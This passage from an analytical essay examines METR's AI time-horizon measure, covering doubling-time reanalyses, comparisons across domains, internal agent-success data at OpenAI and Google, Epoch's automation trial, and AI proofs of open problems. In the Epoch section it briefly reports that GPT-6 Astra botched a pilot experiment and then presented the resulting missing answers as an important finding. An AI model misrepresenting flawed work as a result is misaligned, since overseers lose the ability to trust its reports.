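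The argument is much weaker for recent progress, which covers fewer doublings. On METR's revised tasks, the best horizon rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 320 minutes for Opus 4.5 in about nine months. That is 2.4 doublings, or one every 3.7 months. If METR had overestimated five-hour tasks by a factor of two relative to one-hour tasks, only 1.4 of the doublings would be real, and the doubling time would be 6.4 months, which would remove almost all of the apparent acceleration. Kwa credits his colleague Tom Cunningham with a similar warning that most of the longer tasks have no timings, so a shared error in their estimates could mislead METR about how much progress sped up in 2025.

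The choice of tasks also affects the slope. When METR revised its task set in January 2026, it kept 155 of the 170 original tasks, some of them revised, yet the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days. METR noted that the new figure lies within the old margin of error. But that margin describes how much the result would vary with an entirely new set of tasks, so a set that kept most of the old tasks should have changed the result less.

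A different definition of the horizon can change the slope even more. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defines it as the length of task up to which an AI is more reliable than METR's baseliners. This horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period. The faster figure is probably fragile, because success falls gradually with task length for both people and AI, and when two gently sloping curves cross, a small change in either can move the crossing point a long way. In addition, the baseliners failed many tasks out of boredom or because of how METR paid them, which makes them look easier to beat.

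The trend may not have a steady slope. Moss found that constant exponential growth, accelerating growth, and growth that eventually levels off all fit the data about equally well. Adding the older systems produced a visible bend in the trend around mid-2024. Forecasters therefore have to choose between the doubling time of roughly seven months since 2019 and the shorter recent one, and METR's data alone cannot settle which will continue.

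METR's reply therefore supports the claim that AI ability on this kind of software task has grown exponentially since 2019. It gives much less support to precise claims about the acceleration since 2024, and hardly any to extending the line beyond the tasks METR has measured. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to expect the straight line to continue for tasks longer than 30 hours. If the conversion curve flattens again between a day and a month, a small improvement in ability could move a system's horizon from a day to a month. The horizon could also stall if the curve steepens there, even while AI ability keeps growing as fast as before.

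## Other domains and ordinary work

The reanalyses used the same software tasks as METR, so they can't show whether human time is a good measure of other kinds of work. In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* examined other fields, using published results on existing benchmarks in mathematics, science, programming, computer use, video and several other areas. For each benchmark, METR needed to know how long the tasks take people and how often AI systems complete them. Some benchmarks included human times, but METR had to estimate them for others, so these horizons are rougher than its software figures.

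Developers often publish only a model's overall score, so METR looked for the horizon that would produce that score. Suppose a benchmark has equal numbers of 1-, 4-, 16- and 64-minute tasks, and success falls with length as steeply as it did for GPT-5. A system with an 8-minute horizon would score 50% overall, and one with a one-hour horizon would score about 77%, so a published score of 77% converts to a horizon of about one hour. The conversion makes sense only if the longer tasks are harder for AI.

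The best models of mid-2025 had horizons of roughly one to three hours on competition mathematics, science questions and programming contests, close to METR's figure for software. METR estimates that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use, in which a system has to find the right button on a screen and click on it. This was partly because the models were poor at perceiving what was on the screen. The gap is equal to five to seven doublings. Horizons on computer use were growing about as fast as those on software, so at one doubling every four months, computer use lagged by about two years.

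These levels are now out of date. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a test in which models play the card game Slay the Spire by clicking on the screen, for long stretches and without help. Within six months, the best models went from struggling to finish the game to winning more than 90% of runs at the basic difficulty. At the hardest setting, the best model won 20%, against an estimated 85% for top human players. A game is a narrow test of computer use, but a model that often misread the screen could not win so reliably at the basic difficulty.

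In METR's study, the time a person needs hardly predicted whether models answered questions about videos correctly. A person needs about an hour to answer a question about an hour-long video, mostly because they have to watch it. The question may be no harder than one about a one-minute clip, and a model can take in the whole video at once. Models in the study answered more than half of the questions about hour-long videos correctly. That result is little evidence of whether the same models could do an hour of connected work, even though it could be called a time horizon of over an hour.

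### Ratings by workers and prices paid by clients

A study of ordinary office work found the weakest relationship between how long tasks take people and whether AI succeeds at them. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, published in April 2026 by the economist Matthias Mertens and colleagues, covers more than 3,000 tasks from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations. People do these tasks mainly with text, such as drafting a document or answering a client. Workers in those occupations gave more than 17,000 ratings of whether the AI's output was good enough to use.

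The title contrasts two ways AI might improve. In a crashing wave, AI goes quickly from failing nearly all tasks of a certain length to completing nearly all of them, then does the same with longer ones. In a rising tide, it improves gradually on short and long tasks together. The ratings looked much more like a rising tide, with success falling only slightly as tasks got longer. On tasks that take people three to four hours, models of mid-2024 succeeded about half the time, and by the third quarter of 2025 the rate was about 65%.

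A time horizon is almost meaningless when success depends so little on task length. With a curve as steep as GPT-5's on METR's tasks, a rise in the success rate from 50% to 65% on tasks of three and a half hours would move the 50% horizon to about seven and a half hours. If the curve were much flatter, with a β of 0.1 instead of 0.565, the same improvement would move the horizon to more than 250 hours, though the models would be no better. Nguyen and Fithian cite this study and METR's comparison of domains as challenges to the validity of time horizons outside software.

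The ratings also show that ordinary work is not always harder for AI than METR's tasks. The best models of mid-2024 had software horizons of less than half an hour, yet workers accepted about half of the models' output on text tasks lasting several hours. This is probably partly because the output only had to be of minimally sufficient quality. The format also matters, because a task that someone can describe in a paragraph and judge from one reply leaves out most of the meetings, files and revisions that surround it in a real job.

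Price is another way to estimate how much work a task involves. In February 2025 OpenAI released SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of 1,488 freelance software jobs for which clients had paid a total of $1 million, from $50 for a small repair to $32,000 for a new feature. According to METR, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate, though one would expect expensive jobs to take engineers longer and AI to fail them more often. The METR researcher who reports this considers price a decent stand-in for hours of work and doesn't know why the correlation is missing.

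Price may be a worse stand-in for human time than it looks. A client who gets no good offers may raise the price, so an expensive job could be one that few people wanted or that required knowledge of an obscure part of the program. If so, SWE-Lancer's results reflect prices more than human time. But these are real software jobs, close to METR's subject, and the results don't support the idea that bigger jobs are harder for AI.

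### Horizons measured inside AI companies

AI companies can observe their own staff giving work to AI agents, and these jobs are much closer to ordinary work than benchmark tasks are. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) groups requests from the company's researchers by how long a person would probably need to complete them. A classifier, itself an AI agent, then looks for evidence of whether the coding agent succeeded, and OpenAI leaves out cases where the outcome is uncertain. Over six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group involved at least one human intervention.

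OpenAI's second post of that name, subtitled "The jagged frontier", followed on 18 November. It used an updated method and counted the tasks that agents completed without any intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these figures:

| Estimated human time | Completed without help, March 2026 | Completed without help, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
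| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed what they give agents to do, so the rise does not measure ability alone. If they gave the agents harder work as the agents improved, the true improvement is larger than the measured rise.

Two groups of tasks are just enough to fit the kind of curve METR uses. A rough calculation using the middle of each group puts the 50% horizon at about 51 minutes in the March figures and 2 hours 13 minutes in the October figures. That is a doubling about every five months, close to METR's pace. The 80% horizon barely grew, from about 13 minutes to 16.

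The 80% figures are fragile because they describe short tasks but are extrapolated entirely from tasks of two hours or more. If agents had completed 30% of the four-to-eight-hour tasks in October instead of 35%, the curve would have been steeper, and the 80% horizon would have more than doubled, to 36 minutes, even though the agents had done worse.

Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. From August to mid-October, agents completed an estimated 79% of requests to monitor training runs for problems, but only 25% of requests to write the code that runs finished models for users. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that contrast alongside OpenAI's statement that "humans are still central to AI development". A single horizon for all of OpenAI's research would hide most of this difference.

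Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) also concludes that AI has not significantly accelerated the company's AI research from end to end. Some parts of the research are becoming automated, but people remain involved.

### A gap of 33 to 41 times

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam uses the two companies' data to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do. He finds that, at 80% success, horizons estimated from benchmarks are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. His other ratios imply internal horizons of about 9 minutes for Google and 12 minutes for OpenAI, which is close to the figure calculated above from OpenAI's success rates. Naam adds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend suggests, so the gap is widening.

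The benchmark horizons in the comparison are also estimates. METR has not published horizons for the newest models, so Naam converted their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score, into METR horizons. If he used the same internal figures throughout, the ratios of 33 and 41 correspond to benchmark horizons of a little over six hours. METR's data only loosely constrain the 80% horizon even for models it has tested, and converting from another index adds error.

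The ratios also depend on which models Naam compares. His larger ratios, 133 for OpenAI and 177 for Google, compare the companies' internal results with the best model available anywhere on 1 September, for which he estimates an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. The ratios of 33 and 41 are fairer because they compare each company's results with the model concerned. Naam discusses the objection that Anthropic may simply be far ahead, and he criticizes Anthropic for not publishing comparable data on its own staff's work.

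Another objection is that METR checks that a person can complete each of its tasks, but a researcher may ask a model to fix a bug that lies in somebody else's software or to run an experiment that cannot work. Such requests greatly lower an 80% horizon. If 15% of jobs at every length were impossible, a model would have to complete 94% of the possible ones to complete 80% of all jobs. On GPT-5's curve for METR's original tasks, this would cut the 80% horizon from 25 minutes to less than 5. The 50% horizon would fall proportionally much less, from 137 minutes to about 89.

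METR's and OpenAI's human times may refer to different people. METR's are for newcomers to a project, and newcomers took 6 to 16 times as long as the maintainers on repairs to METR's own code. OpenAI's are for "a human", who could be a newcomer or the researcher who made the request. If OpenAI's estimates describe its own researchers, this difference could explain much of a 33-fold gap, even if the agents were no worse at the work.

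Human help also complicates the comparison. Nobody can step in during METR's tests, so an agent has time to find and correct its own mistakes. A busy researcher who sees an agent making a mistake will probably correct it at once, and the task then no longer counts as completed without help, even if the agent would have fixed the mistake alone.

Some differences make the internal figures look better than they should by leaving out failures. Researchers choose what to delegate, and they presumably keep the jobs they expect an agent to do badly. OpenAI also excludes tasks with uncertain outcomes, which probably include a lot of work that is hard to judge.

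The gap is therefore probably real, but its size is very uncertain. Without help, the agents completed only about a third of six-hour jobs from researchers at OpenAI, far fewer than a benchmark estimate of six hours at 80% success would suggest. But the ratio of 33 combines a difference in ability with differences in whose time was counted, which jobs were possible and who was allowed to help. The ratio amounts to about five doublings, and its effect on a forecast depends on whether the gap stays the same or grows.

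### Epoch tries to automate its own work

Epoch tested whether AI could do its employees' work to the standard it expects of them. Mantell and Stewart describe the design, and *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports the first full round, from October. Six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and the design of research projects. Each model had its own workspace, a Google account, and about as much background information as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

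Epoch used a rubric for every task, listing requirements it would also apply to an employee's work. It would consider a task safe to automate only if a model met all of them. The two highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average.

Hong and colleagues stress that a score of 65% is still a failed task. Epoch would have rejected the work or sent it back if a person had submitted it, and somebody would have had to find and fix each mistake. The requirements AI meets may also be the easy ones, so 65% doesn't mean it is about two thirds of the way to doing the job. For instance, the models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into feasible experiments.

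GPT-6 Astra, for example, showed poor judgment in a pilot experiment on other AI models. It gave them too few tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, so 22% of the runs could not produce any answer. Astra then presented the missing answers as an important finding about the models' abilities. A test that checked only whether the program had run and produced a results file would have passed this work.

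In the graphic design task, Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch's style but produced a chart with too much information, while Epoch's own designer produced a simple one. The models generally did better at coding and data analysis, where the goal is clear, than at picking up a style from examples or interpreting results.

Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard for an employee. This is good evidence that a high benchmark score does not guarantee usable work. It is weaker evidence about how far the models fall short, because the test covers only a few tasks at a single organisation, and a model that meets 95% of the requirements fails just as one that meets 20% does.

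The test also leaves out tasks AI can already do. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 produced an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time, and the organisation now partly automates that step. If Epoch keeps removing tasks once models master them, the remaining tasks will always make AI look unready, even as it does more of the organisation's work.

### Missing context

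Epoch's models had the background of a new employee, like the people METR times. Agents also perform like newcomers. When they attempted the repairs to METR's own code, the newcomers' times predicted their success much better than the maintainers' times did.

In METR's randomised trial of early 2025, sixteen experienced developers did 246 tasks on open-source projects that they had worked on for years. The tasks took 19% longer when the developers were allowed to use AI tools, although they had expected the tools to save time. The models of the time did well on isolated tasks of similar length, but they had little information about these projects, which the developers knew well. Models have improved enormously since then, so the 19% figure is only of historical interest, but knowing the project is still an advantage.

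Agents can overcome this disadvantage when the information is written down where they can find it. OpenAI reports that its agents are very good at solving problems with the company's internal research systems, which no outsider would know about. Attendance fell during 2026 at the office hours several teams held to help colleagues, and one team stopped holding them. An agent can search code and records in seconds, but it has much more trouble with what people agreed on in conversation or never put into words, as Ho found when he considered which of his emails a model could answer.

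### Messy tasks

METR estimates that each messy feature lowers agents' success rate by about 8 percentage points, but its tasks were fairly tidy, with an average of 3.2 such features. If the effect stayed the same up to 10 features, success would fall by about 54 points, and an agent with a 50% chance on an average task would end up below zero. The effect therefore can't be constant over that range, and METR had no tasks messy enough to measure how it changes.

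METR notes that most human projects that last months require collaboration, but none of its tasks involve an agent going back and forth with a person. METR could not say whether an AI with a three-year horizon could do a three-year project with a manager's usual feedback or entirely alone. At OpenAI, most of the long tasks that succeeded included human feedback.

Messiness would also explain much of the pattern at Epoch, where the models were weakest on tasks with open goals. These tasks are hard partly because they require deciding what is worth investigating, and OpenAI found that high-level planning still made up a minimal fraction of its agents' output. OpenAI's other contrast, between monitoring training runs and writing code for running models, is harder to explain by messiness. The two kinds of work also differ in how much mistakes matter and how easy they are to notice.

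### Human grading

A program can check whether code gives the right outputs, but an employer also cares whether colleagues can understand and maintain it. In August 2025 METR had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 real jobs from open-source software projects. Its code passed the projects' automatic tests on 38% of the jobs, but when researchers read the code, they judged none of it ready to use. The main program was often right, but the documentation, tests or code quality were inadequate. METR estimated that a person would need another 20 to 30 minutes to make each passing attempt ready to use, about a third of the time for the whole job.

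METR returned to this problem in March 2026 and asked open-source maintainers to review AI-written fixes that had passed the automatic tests of a well-known benchmark. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the fixes, even after METR adjusted for how inconsistent such decisions are.

The gap can be much larger outside software. A reader commenting on the article by Hong and colleagues cited the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of 240 freelance projects in 23 fields, including design and video. People judge whether a client would accept the result. In tests in late 2025, the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects, and GPT-5 completed 1.7%. Half of the projects had taken the freelancers more than about 11 hours. GPT-5's curve on METR's tasks predicts a success rate of about 20% for 11-hour tasks.

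Of the failures, 45.6% were below professional standard and 35.7% were incomplete or malformed. These figures are a year old and don't cover the models of late 2026. They show that a system's results on long tasks can fall by a factor of ten or more when both the field and the judge change, but not how much of the fall comes from each change.

### More than 50% reliability

A 50% success rate is convenient for measurement, but few people would delegate work to an assistant who fails half the time without saying when. Delegating can still be worthwhile if checking is quick and failures do no harm. A programmer can test the code and discard bad attempts, but an AI that pays suppliers has to make nearly every payment correctly.

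Nobody can yet measure horizons at success rates that high. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 very different tasks at each length, more than its whole set of 228. Faulty tasks would also have to make up much less than 1% of the set. If 2% of the tasks were broken, even a perfect system would score only 98%, and its 99% horizon would come out as zero.

METR expects horizons at high reliability to follow a similar trend to the ones it can measure, because the 50% and 80% trends have been so alike. But METR fits both with a single curve, so they are not independent evidence. Judging by OpenAI's figures, agents may instead be improving mainly on long tasks they used to fail, and hardly at all in how often they finish short ones. If so, AI will become useful for many long jobs whose results people can check, well before anyone can leave it alone with short jobs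 whose results can't be checked.

Longer horizons also do not reduce human work proportionally. METR points out that an AI with twice the horizon might need half as many interventions, but each would probably take longer because the AI fails in more complicated ways. For example, a person who used to correct ten mistakes an hour at one minute each might now correct five at two minutes each, and would save no time. To convert a horizon into a speedup, one would have to record how long people spend writing instructions, waiting, checking results and doing parts of the work themselves.

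## Tasks that require a new idea: Shannon's theory and the open problems solved in 2026

Claude Shannon, an engineer at Bell Labs, took about five years to develop information theory, the mathematics behind digital communication. Roald Amundsen took about three years to sail through the Northwest Passage. In the LessWrong post *The “Length” of “Horizons”*, Scholl (2025) asks whether Amundsen's achievement was therefore "⅗ as hard".

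METR's formula is based on doublings of time, so it would give a different but equally odd result. Five years is about three quarters of a doubling longer than three years, which on GPT-5's curve would lower the odds of success by about a third. An AI with an even chance of completing Amundsen's voyage would therefore have about a 40% chance of inventing information theory.

The figure of five years also leaves out what made Shannon's work hard. Part of the difficulty was seeing that an engineer can ignore what a message means and measure only how unlikely it was. In Shannon's theory, an event with probability *p* carries −log₂ *p* bits of information. The average for a source of messages is −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, which is 1 bit per toss for a fair coin and about 0.47 bits for a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. A student can learn this definition in an afternoon, but nobody knows how long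 the same student would have needed to think of it.

Scholl's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Human time is a general measure of difficulty only if the time a task takes shows how hard it is.
2. Tasks can be hard in unrelated ways. Digging a canal across Mexico takes energy, persuading Vladimir Putin to end a war takes influence, and discovering the laws of electromagnetism takes scientific insight.
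3. METR's tasks have precise, automatically checkable criteria for success, and none of them requires a novel thought.
4. Dangerous AI would need abilities that do require novel thoughts, such as inventing better designs for AI systems.
5. So a growing time horizon on METR's tasks is weak evidence about when dangerous AI will arrive.

Scholl adds that problems with known criteria for success tend to be easier, because their solutions are usually closer to what people already know. Companies can also train AI most effectively on these problems. But he makes an exception for some famous open problems in science and mathematics, which have exact criteria for success although nobody has solved them. This exception became important in 2026, when some open problems were solved.

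### How good is the objection?

Some commenters accept that human time is a crude measure but defend the trend anyway. One compares it with the scaling laws of language models. No theory explains why a model that predicts text slightly better should also be better at so many useful tasks, yet it usually is. On this view, METR found a regularity and doesn't need to show that every kind of difficulty converts into hours. Scholl answers that the evidence for scaling laws is stronger, and that it is unclear what even those laws imply about dates. The commenter's defense works for forecasts about more software tasks of the same kind. It doesn't answer the fourth step of the argument, because a regularity among tasks that need no new ideas may not extend to tasks that do.

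Scholl proposes testing the time horizon by asking whether it could describe what made Isaac Newton or James Watt unusually productive. Another commenter accepts that it couldn't, but objects that AI systems may have different limits from people. For example, working memory predicts a lot about human intelligence, but might predict nothing among aliens who all had vast amounts of it. Scholl agrees that AI minds may be very different, but thinks humans are still the main source of evidence about capable agents. The commenter seems right that a measure can be useful for machines even if it is useless for ranking Newton.

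A third reply distinguishes long tasks that are repetitive, like digging a canal, from long tasks in which people spend the time trying approaches and correcting their picture of the problem. In the second kind, more hours mean more searching, so human time does measure something relevant. This distinction deals with the canal example but not with Shannon's theory, because the length of a search depends on where it starts, and somebody who starts with the right idea may hardly need to search at all.

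The most important reply for forecasts is that AI could speed up discovery without having the ideas itself. If AI can write and run many more experiments, its builders might find a better design sooner. The commenter who relays this argument says that rejecting it requires believing both that such an AI gives no help in choosing experiments and that the experiments would use up the available computing power before they produced anything useful. The commenter finds both fairly easy to believe. Scholl thinks the argument may be right but that it makes dates harder to forecast, because nobody knows how much faster research goes when researchers have more free time.

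One commenter suggests measuring difficulty by the length of the hint needed by a solver who can follow a chain of reasoning but isn't very clever. A hint that picks out one idea from about 1,000 candidates is 10 bits long, and every further bit doubles the number of candidates. Hint length suits conjecture tasks better than time does. For example, the owner of the café with poor sales on alternate Thursdays needed only a few words about a street market, however long it might have taken to think of them. But a researcher must already have the solution to find the shortest hint.

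### Why an open problem has no human time

The unique games conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot proposed in 2002, concerns a kind of colouring puzzle. Lines connect pairs of points, and each line has a rule by which the colour of one point fixes the colour of the other. If some colouring obeys every rule, it is easy to find by trying each colour for one point and following the lines. The conjecture says that, with enough colours, it is NP-hard to tell puzzles in which the best colouring obeys, say, 99% of the rules from puzzles in which no colouring obeys even 1%. A fast method for telling them apart would then also solve thousands of other problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

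Khot's conjecture mattered because it implies that, for a whole group of optimization problems, doing even slightly better than a standard approximation is NP-hard. OpenAI released an AI proof of the conjecture on 6 October 2026, among 372 mathematical results. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that the proof comes with a certificate in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Dana Moshkovitz, the wife of computer scientist Scott Aaronson, had worked towards a proof for as long as he had known her.

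To place this achievement on METR's scale, we would need to know how long a skilled person takes to prove the conjecture. The 24 years from Khot's proposal to the proof are calendar time. That number would have been the same if everyone had ignored the conjecture until 2025, or if ten times as many people had worked on it.

Adding up all the hours that people spent on the problem doesn't work either. Human time is how long one person would take working from start to finish, whereas the total combines the hours of many people who worked in parallel and often tried the same things. More importantly, none of them solved the problem, and METR averages only the times of successful attempts.

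Failed attempts contain some information, as ErnestScribbler showed by counting them in METR's data. Suppose 100 researchers had each spent 2,000 hours on a problem, and every hour of work had the same small chance of producing the proof. After 200,000 hours without success, we could be 95% confident that the average time needed is more than about 67,000 hours (200,000 divided by 3), or 33 working years. This is only a lower limit, so the true figure could be 50 years or 5,000. The assumption of a constant chance per hour is also surely wrong for problems that a single idea can solve.

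The hours researchers spent on the problem also changed it for whoever came next. In 2018 Khot, Dor Minzer and Muli Safra completed a proof of a weaker version, and AI systems can build on published work just as people can. On 11 September 2026 friends who had heard rumours of OpenAI's proof began asking Minzer whether he was close to settling the full conjecture. Three computer scientists then hurried to publish a milestone of their own, according to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026). The time people would still have needed to settle the conjecture was probably much shorter in September 2026 than in 2002, but nobody knows by how much.

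No one can measure it now either. Moshkovitz thinks there may be another proof, based on a more natural method. If she found one within six months, that would be the time needed by someone who already knew the conjecture was true and had a proof to study.

Other problems solved in 2026 have the same difficulty. Multiplying two *n* by *n* tables of numbers takes roughly *n*^ω steps, and researchers had been trying since the late 1960s to find the smallest possible ω. The school method gives 3, and by 2026 the best known value was about 2.37. Many experts were extremely confident that the answer was 2. Aaronson's post of 25 November 2026 recounts how OpenAI's systems proved that it is exactly 9/4. A mathematician trying to prove that ω equals 2 could have worked forever without finishing, because the statement is false.

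An apparent solution to an open problem may turn out to be wrong, and any human time recorded for it would then have to be deleted. Aaronson and Andris Ambainis proposed a conjecture about the limits of quantum computers in 2009. An apparent proof in 2019 was wrong, and an AI proved the conjecture in November 2026 (Aaronson, 2026, *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*).

METR records only success or failure, which also leaves out partial success. The computer scientist Henry Yuen spent a couple of years of graduate school on quantum parallel repetition, a question on which OpenAI announced a result in the summer of 2026. Yuen's work led to good papers but left the main question open. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* (2026), he counts what came of those years among his proudest work.

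Estimating a time horizon also requires a success rate, which depends on how many problems the AI failed to solve. The 372 results include only successes. If a system solved 1% of the open problems it attempted, METR's method would count 99 of every 100 attempts as failures, and the system's 50% horizon would be far shorter than the time people need to solve these problems. But if a computer can check the proofs, the system could try 1,000 problems and produce ten breakthroughs. Lewis argues more generally that for work like scientific breakthroughs, any success rate would be transformative and a higher one would only be a bonus.

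So the yardstick misses some of AI's greatest successes. METR's chart would look the same if OpenAI's systems had failed on all 372 problems. The chart also didn't show that these successes were coming. The Riemann hypothesis concerns the distribution of the prime numbers, and Bernhard Riemann put it aside in 1859 after "some fleeting vain attempts" to prove it. At a dinner in November 2026, somebody asked Aaronson whether an AI proof of the hypothesis was still several years away. He replied that one couldn't be sure of such things any more. The next morning he read that the mathematician Levent Alpöge had used Anthropic's models to prove a more general version, in 17.4 million lines of Lean code (Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*).

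### Inventing what a proof needs

When a mathematician proves a conjecture, somebody has already chosen the question and stated exactly what would count as an answer. But proofs differ in how much invention they require. Some combine known methods in a long calculation, while others need an object that nobody has thought of before.

Judging by Moshkovitz's first impressions, the unique games proof is one of the inventive ones. Proofs in this area usually replace each colour with a long string of bits, using a code that lets a checker catch errors by reading only a few of them. The best-known choice, the long code, records the answer to every possible yes-or-no question about the colour. With 10 possible colours, that takes 2¹⁰, or 1,024, bits. Researchers also had a more compact version, the short code. Moshkovitz wrote to Aaronson that the AI's proof uses neither and instead "invents a completely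 new bizarre code", built recursively from smaller versions of itself.

She sent these messages on the evening of the release, when apparently nobody had understood the proof. She found it so badly written that she needed an AI's help to read it, and many of its citations seemed irrelevant to her. The Lean certificate shows that the proof is correct, but a computer can't certify that an idea is new. Still, she knew the problem well enough to recognise a standard code, so her surprise is good evidence that this one wasn't standard.

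An algorithm from the following month gives clearer evidence of where the ideas came from. A minimum spanning tree is the cheapest set of links that connects a whole network, such as cables joining a group of towns. Since 1995 computer scientists have had a method whose running time grows only in proportion to the number of possible links, but it relies on random choices. The best method without random choices, from 2000, was slower by a factor that grows so slowly that it never exceeds about four for any network anyone could build. Removing that factor has almost no practical value, but it was an open problem because nobody could see how to do it.

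On 23 November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a method that removes it. They wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI" (OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra) and that they had verified, simplified and clarified the result. Their statement is convincing because researchers have good reason to claim credit for their own ideas. Aaronson (2026) draws attention to the paper in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*.

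These two cases show that AI can invent what a proof or an algorithm needs, but they don't settle whether it can decide what to define before there is anything to prove, as Shannon had to. Khot had already stated the unique games conjecture precisely, and computer scientists had wanted a faster spanning tree algorithm for decades.

Scholl draws a similar distinction in a footnote. He expects to be least impressed when an AI solves a problem for which people could measure partial progress, more impressed when they could recognise only a complete solution, and most impressed when they could do neither. The Riemann hypothesis belongs in the middle group, and many open problems in physics belong in the last.

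Mathematicians have tended to reward proofs more than questions. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis describes the profession's unwritten rules, under which definitions earn no credit, writing explanations counts against you, and the best jobs go to whoever proved the hardest theorems. If he is right, lists of famous open problems give a one-sided picture of what mathematicians do, because they contain the parts of the work that are easiest to state and check. Moshkovitz can imagine mathematics becoming "heavenly" for people with vision and creative ideas, because AI could help them check and carry out those ideas.

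### METR's tests of judgment

METR tested this kind of work, which is harder to check, in its November 2026 update, which also introduced its longer software tasks. In one task, models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs. This is close to choosing a research question, because a good design has to address an important, unanswered question that a feasible experiment can settle. In another task, models rated philosophical arguments, and METR compared the models with people.

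METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models rated arguments less well than people did. But Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises MIT Technology Review's report, says that some newer models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, now reach what METR calls "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations. A year earlier, the best models were "clearly below the bar".

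Some designs could be above the bar even though none was useful, most likely because "above the bar" describes the quality of the work, while "useful" describes whether a busy organisation would carry it out. A proposal can be clear, workable and about as good as the scoring guide requires without giving METR's researchers any information they want. The headline that none was useful is accurate about the level but leaves out a substantial improvement within a year.

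The significance of the count of zero also depends on how people would have done. Most of human researchers' ideas for new evaluations are probably not worth building either. A junior researcher might need dozens of attempts to produce one that METR would use, in which case we could conclude little from a few dozen failures by a model.

The test of philosophical arguments is almost certainly Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA), since METR had already used it that year on Opus 5.5 and on Claude Mythos 5.1, the latter reported in September (METR, 2026). Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, 2026) built LMCA for questions that have no accessible right answer and no agreed method, but on which people can make progress by debating. They give the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a question outside this category.

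Each item in LMCA consists of a short text that defends a position and a critique of it. Experts and the model each rate the critique from 0 to 1 on several qualities, including how central its target is, how strongly it attacks that target and whether its claims are correct, and then give an overall rating.

One of the texts is a supposed derivation of a moral conclusion from facts alone: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline; all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true; therefore Bertie ought to marry Madeline. According to one critique, the statement about what she believes already contains an "ought". This is wrong because reporting someone's moral belief is not a moral claim. The "ought" comes in with the statement that all her beliefs are true. Three experts gave the critique overall ratings of 0, 0 and 0.05. Claude Opus 4, a model from 2025, called the critique's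 claims correct and rated its strength at 0.9.

According to Epoch AI, the score is the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. Because experts disagree among themselves, even a perfect judge would score only about 85. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* that by August 2026 the dataset had grown to 1,461 critiques and the best models were still well below that limit. They loosely expect the best models to approach it from about August 2027.

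An expert takes about 5 to 15 minutes to rate a short item. That makes rating an easy task by human time, since people need far longer for the software tasks that the same models usually complete. Yet the models rated items worse than people did, while solving problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. We would expect neither result if human time measured difficulty for AI in general.

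LMCA has weaknesses as a measure of judgment. One researcher, Emery Cooper, rated nearly all the critiques, so a model may lose points for disagreeing with her on matters where reasonable philosophers differ. Cooper and colleagues partly addressed this by having four to six people independently rate about 50 critiques. The raters agreed with each other much more than models agreed with them. A model could also do well by recognising the style of a critique without judging its argument, because critiques written by AI are more often weak and long ones written by the researchers are almost always strong. Finally, a system that could judge arguments perfectly might still be poor at thinking of questions.

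Scores on the broader Conceptual Reasoning Index, of which LMCA makes up 60%, have risen along a roughly straight line since late 2024. A time horizon that doubles every few months can reflect the same kind of steady rise, because in METR's formula the horizon doubles regularly when the underlying ability score rises along a straight line. Judgment could therefore be improving as steadily as coding, from a lower starting point. Matt Putz, a contributor to the METR report, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

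Other tests by METR in 2026 gave similar results. In June, Claude Mythos 5 solved some software tasks that no public model METR had tested could do. On a more open-ended research task, METR (2026) found that it chose poorly which measures of success to use and which information to prioritise. In September, METR judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. METR (2026) published these observations in November.

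### Hypotheses about nature

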